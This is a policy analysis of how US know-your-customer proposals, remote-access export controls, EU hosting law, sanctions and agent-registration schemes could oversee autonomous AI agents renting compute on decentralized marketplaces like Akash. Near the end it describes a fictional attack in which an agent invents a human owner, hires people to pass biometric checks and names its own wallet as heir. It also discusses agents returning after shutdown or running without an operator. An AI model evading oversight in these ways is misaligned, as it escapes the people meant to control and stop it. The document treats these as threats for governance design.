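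The Commerce Department doesn't seem to have finalized its 2024 proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an automated index, shows no final version. Neither is strong evidence of the rule's status in December 2026, but a bill from June also suggests that it isn't final. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reports that the Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The bill's sponsors would have less need for a voluntary scheme if the 2024 rule were already producing reports.

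Trump's order lists what a seller should record about a foreign customer, including a name, address, email, telephone number, IP addresses and means of payment, which can include a crypto wallet address. Under such a rule, an agent's operator could pay in crypto but couldn't be known only by a wallet address, as they can on Akash.

#### Would the rule cover a marketplace?

Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Services Compliance* quotes the proposed definition of IaaS, which covers services, including free trials, that provide computing resources on which the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". An Akash lease and a container on Dispersed both fit this definition. A Render job probably doesn't, because it runs on existing rendering software.

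A US provider is any US person who offers such a service, including an American reseller. The definition doesn't exclude someone with a single machine. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) describes the proposal as covering services that Americans own or that operate on American territory. The table applies these definitions to parties on the marketplaces, but Commerce has not ruled on any of those parties.

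| Party | Likely position under the 2024 proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| io.net, inc. | US provider | A New York company rents out the machines |
| Overclock Labs, for Akash Console customers | US provider or reseller | It signs the leases for its customers |
| Overclock Labs, for wallet leases | Probably outside | It neither owns the machine nor signs the lease |
| An American with one GPU on Akash | US provider | A US person offers computing on which tenants run their own software |
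| A foreigner who relists an American host's server | Foreign reseller | The American host would have to make the reseller check tenants |
| A foreigner with a machine at home abroad | Outside | No American person or service is involved |
| A company selling only model answers | Probably outside | The customer can't install software |

The proposal fits a decentralized marketplace poorly, as the case of the American with one GPU shows. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of a provider ignores who has access to customer information. On an Akash wallet lease, the node provider receives an address and a manifest, and neither it nor anyone else has the customer's name. On a Console lease, Overclock Labs has the customer's email address, but the node provider doesn't.

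The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that sellers would have up to a year to comply, and that small resellers could rely on their supplier's identification programme. Relying on the supplier helps a reseller whose supplier deals with the same customers, but it wouldn't help an Akash node provider that rents its server from a host, because the host doesn't know who the provider's tenants are.

The proposal also assumes that a customer has a nationality. If an AI agent applied, the seller would have to find the person or company behind it, or decide whether to serve a customer it couldn't verify.

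### Renting a chip across a border

American export controls restrict where companies may send advanced AI chips, but mostly not who may use them over the internet. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud services as exports. A Chinese company that can't buy an H100 can therefore often rent one in Southeast Asia or the Middle East. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports of rented capacity equal to 670,000 H100s, which would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%.

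The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled technology. Commerce would first have to find that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill leaves Commerce to decide later which chips and countries the controls would cover.

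Senator Dave McCormick's office announced a Senate version in December 2025 (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). According to IAPS, it is narrower, covering only rented infrastructure and only customers connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms, because a customer who can't rent a bare machine could train a model on one of those platforms instead.

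Neither version had become law by 30 July 2026, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the Senate had not yet voted. Freshfields saw a meaningful chance that the measure would pass, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported a move to add three China-focused export controls to that bill, but the remote-access measure doesn't seem to have been one of them.

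According to Freshfields, negligence about the remote access is enough to meet the House bill's standard of knowledge, so an H100 owner who rents out a node without asking where the tenant is might not be able to plead ignorance. Such a rule could make sellers identify customers even without an explicit KYC requirement. It would do little about an agent on a $5 server, which doesn't need a controlled chip.

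The House text might also apply to agents that buy model answers, since IAPS reads its definition as covering online software. According to IAPS, Commerce has already tried to restrict models separately, by telling Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic shut down access in response, although it was unclear whether the law Commerce relied on covered remote use. A government can therefore sometimes cut off an agent's model without knowing that the agent exists, but other customers lose access too.

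### What a European host must do after a complaint

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, treats cloud computing and web hosting as hosting services. A host isn't liable for a customer's illegal material if it doesn't know about it. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access to keep that protection. The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor customers.

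Every host must give people an electronic way to report illegal content. A valid notice explains why the material is illegal, gives its exact location, identifies the complainant in most cases, and includes a statement of good faith. Once a host receives such a notice, it is treated as knowing about the material if a careful host could see that it was illegal without detailed legal analysis. That would normally be true of a fake bank login page but might not be true of a disputed investment offer.

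Small hosts aren't exempt from these duties. Someone in Germany who rents out a GPU through Akash probably counts as a host, and would need to accept complaints even though Akash lets node providers leave their contact details blank. A node provider who had promised a tenant 30 days' notice would still have to act, since they could stop the container at once.

The host can do all of this without knowing who the tenant is, because it acts on the material. It normally has to tell the tenant why it removed the material, but only if it has the tenant's electronic contact details. A tenant known only by a wallet address may therefore get no explanation, which would make the decision harder for an honest tenant to contest.

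The Act is less suited to finding the operator. It lets an authority order a host to disclose information about a customer, but only information the host already collected to provide its service. Since August 2026, separate EU rules on electronic evidence have let prosecutors in one member state demand data directly from a host in another, which must normally respond within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. For a wallet lease, the host may have only the manifest, connection records and a wallet address.

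The definitions also leave a gap, because the Act describes a customer as a natural or legal person and an agent is neither. A court would probably treat whoever deployed the agent as the customer, even if nobody could name that person. But an agent that does lawful work after its operator has disappeared isn't illegal content, and a complaint that nobody is in charge of it wouldn't oblige the host to remove it. A host that wanted to remove it would have to rely on its own terms.

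### Sanctions and the unknown tenant

US sanctions forbid Americans to provide most services to people and companies on a Treasury blacklist, and to companies at least half owned by blacklisted people. They also forbid most dealings with a few countries, including Iran and North Korea. Civil liability is strict, so the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can fine a seller that didn't know who its customer was. OFAC treats good screening as a reason to reduce a penalty.

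An American node provider can check a tenant's wallet against the addresses OFAC publishes, but the tenant can switch to a new wallet. The provider can learn more from the IP address of the connection that delivers the manifest. A VPN can disguise the tenant's location, but ignoring the IP address is risky. In 2021 the payment company BitPay agreed to pay $507,375 after serving buyers in sanctioned countries. It had screened its direct customers, the merchants, but not the location data it held on the merchants' buyers. A marketplace could make the same mistake if it checks its business customers but ignores the people renting through them.

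OFAC can also sanction the seller. In May 2025 it sanctioned Funnull, a company in the Philippines that bought IP addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to operators of investment scams. In July it sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host that served ransomware gangs. American data centres and payment companies then had to stop dealing with them. A foreign node provider that knowingly hosted a criminal agent could also be sanctioned, but an ordinary provider that failed to identify a tenant is an unlikely target.

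### Tornado Cash and software without an owner

An agent without an operator raises a further problem, because sanctions apply to people and their property. The nearest precedent is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that mixes users' deposits so that outsiders can't easily link a withdrawal to its source. OFAC blacklisted it in August 2022, alleging that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars.

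Six Tornado Cash users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The law lets OFAC block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The contracts at issue were immutable, meaning nobody could change or delete them or stop anyone from using them. The court held that something nobody can own or control isn't property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist in March 2025, and the following month a district court barred it from restoring the sanctions on those contracts.

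The Tornado Cash ruling gives a self-funding agent little protection, because the owner of the machine it rents can exclude it, whereas nobody could exclude users from the Tornado Cash contracts. If only the agent has the key to its wallet and its operator is dead, it is less clear whether anyone owns the wallet, and OFAC couldn't easily argue that a foreign person had an interest in the money. OFAC could still act against a node provider that dealt with sanctioned people.

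Courts have been harder on the people who built Tornado Cash. A Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. In New York, a jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions, so prosecutors could try him again on both. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

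Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said the department wouldn't approve new charges of that type against developers whose software is truly decentralized and who don't control users' money. Overclock Labs could argue that it similarly lacks control over Akash's wallet leases, although the policy can change and concerns money transmission. A node provider would have a weaker argument because it can see the machine, gets paid for each lease and can switch the agent off. A prosecutor could charge the provider if they could show that it knew about a crime.

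### Identity checks designed for AI

The idea of using know-your-customer (KYC) checks to oversee AI computing owes much to Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrowed the method from banking and proposed that cloud companies identify customers who use enough computing to build the most advanced models, and that the companies keep records and report high-risk cases. A cloud company can limit or suspend a customer's use at any time, which is impossible once a chip has been sold. Egan and Heim wanted a computing threshold that adjusted as the technology changed and spared ordinary developers.

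*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader role for cloud companies, which would protect models and equipment from theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. Biden's order had meanwhile made part of this idea government policy, initially setting the threshold for reporting large training runs at $10^{26}$ operations. The rule BIS proposed in 2024 left the technical definition of a reportable model to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

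Such a threshold won't catch a small agent. Suppose that a GPU performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, which is roughly 40% of an H100's advertised maximum for this type of work. To reach the threshold, it would need:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ years}$$

Akash's highest recent count was 452 GPUs. If all of them were H100s and could work together without losing efficiency, they would take more than 17 years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,000 H100s. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, which would take one H100 about 790 years.

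A threshold low enough to cover AI agents would also cover students, small businesses and most other customers, because an agent uses a model that somebody else has already trained and may need only a few hours of computing a month to commit fraud. Egan and Heim chose a high threshold to avoid this, so their proposal shouldn't be faulted for missing agents. A KYC rule aimed at agents would need a different trigger, such as renting any machine that can run the customer's own software.

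### The case for and against wider checks

The best argument for checking every tenant is that it would make it harder for an agent to return after being shut down. If node providers remove an Akash agent after each day online and it returns in three minutes, it is offline 0.2% of the time. If each return required a new verified identity that took a day to obtain, it would be offline half the time. Checks could also deter operators who want to stay anonymous, and would tell a court where to send an order.

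An identity check can cut off an agent only if the agent has no spare identity and every seller that could host it runs the check. Some companies that commented on the American proposal doubted that it would work, because malicious customers know how to avoid verification. Criminals can buy stolen documents or pay someone to open an account. But hiring someone costs money, and that person may talk to investigators, so the check may still slow down criminals who can get past it.

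Privacy is a serious objection to identity checks on a decentralized marketplace. If a rule covered individual node providers, a tenant might have to send a copy of their passport to a stranger with a gaming PC, who has no security staff or regulator as a bank does, and send it again each time they moved to another provider. Commenters also asked Commerce to keep any rule consistent with European and Californian privacy law.

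*Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* compares the proposed duties to those of the financial industry and calls them potentially burdensome. Akash has 43,540 new leases a quarter and 58 node providers, so the average provider starts about 250 leases a month. If it paid $1.50 to verify the tenant for each one, it would spend roughly $375 a month, about a quarter of its $1,455 in monthly lease income. Checking returning tenants only once would cost much less, and a marketplace that checked each tenant once for all its node providers would reduce the cost further. That saving would favour company marketplaces such as io.net over networks where nobody is in charge of sign-up.

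Commenters also warned Commerce that foreign customers might move to companies based abroad. On Akash, moving can be as simple as accepting a different bid. An American rule could therefore push unidentified tenants to foreign node providers without reducing how many such tenants there are. Such a rule would be more effective for scarce GPUs.

Commerce's proposal would let a seller adapt its checks to its size and risks, or apply for an exemption if it had a good programme for preventing abuse. A node provider that responded quickly to complaints and kept connection records might qualify for the exemption, though someone with one machine might find applying harder than running the checks.

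### Registering the agent or naming a person

A government could instead require identification for the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a digital identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of how the agent normally behaves, a cryptographic key, and a delegation that links the agent's actions to a responsible human. The delegation has an expiry date and can include a spending limit. The human signs it, so they can't later deny having authorised the agent.

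A node provider would check the delegation before accepting a lease and refuse an agent whose permission had expired. The check could be automatic, like Akash's bidding rules. If a trusted organisation held the person's name, the provider wouldn't need to see it. The model fingerprint would be harder to use, because an agent that buys a model's answers from a company doesn't have the model's files, so the company would have to vouch for them.

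A larger difficulty is that node providers can't reliably tell an agent from any other program. If only agents had to register, an operator could describe an agent as a website and rent without registering. If every tenant had to show a delegation, the scheme would amount to KYC for everyone. Registration would be most useful to honest operators, who could show it to get better terms or keep a machine while someone investigated a complaint.

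Hu and Fangting explore what happens when the named person dies. Their fictional standard requires each agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir, who can claim the agent once the owner's death is confirmed. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

Hu and Fangting then consider attacks on their own design. People forge death certificates to steal agents, or hide a death to keep an agent running. In the last attack, the agent invents its owner. It buys identity credentials, hires people to pass biometric checks, and names a wallet of its own as the heir. Every record is in order, but no independent person controls the agent. Hu and Fangting conclude that each stronger check leads to a better imitation of a human.

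That warning is fair for a register that checks identity once and never contacts the owner again. A scheme could require the named person to renew the delegation every few months by appearing at a notary or a bank, and let it lapse if they don't. An agent could still hire an impostor, but it would need the same willing person each time, and that person would risk prosecution.

The named person must also be able to stop the agent. On Akash's wallet route, an operator without the private key can't close the lease, so even a correct entry in the register might not help in an emergency. A useful rule would require the person to hold a second key that can end the lease but can't spend the agent's money. Akash would have to support such a key, and the node provider would have to refuse any registered agent without one. If the person didn't respond to a complaint in time, the node provider would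 switch off the machine.
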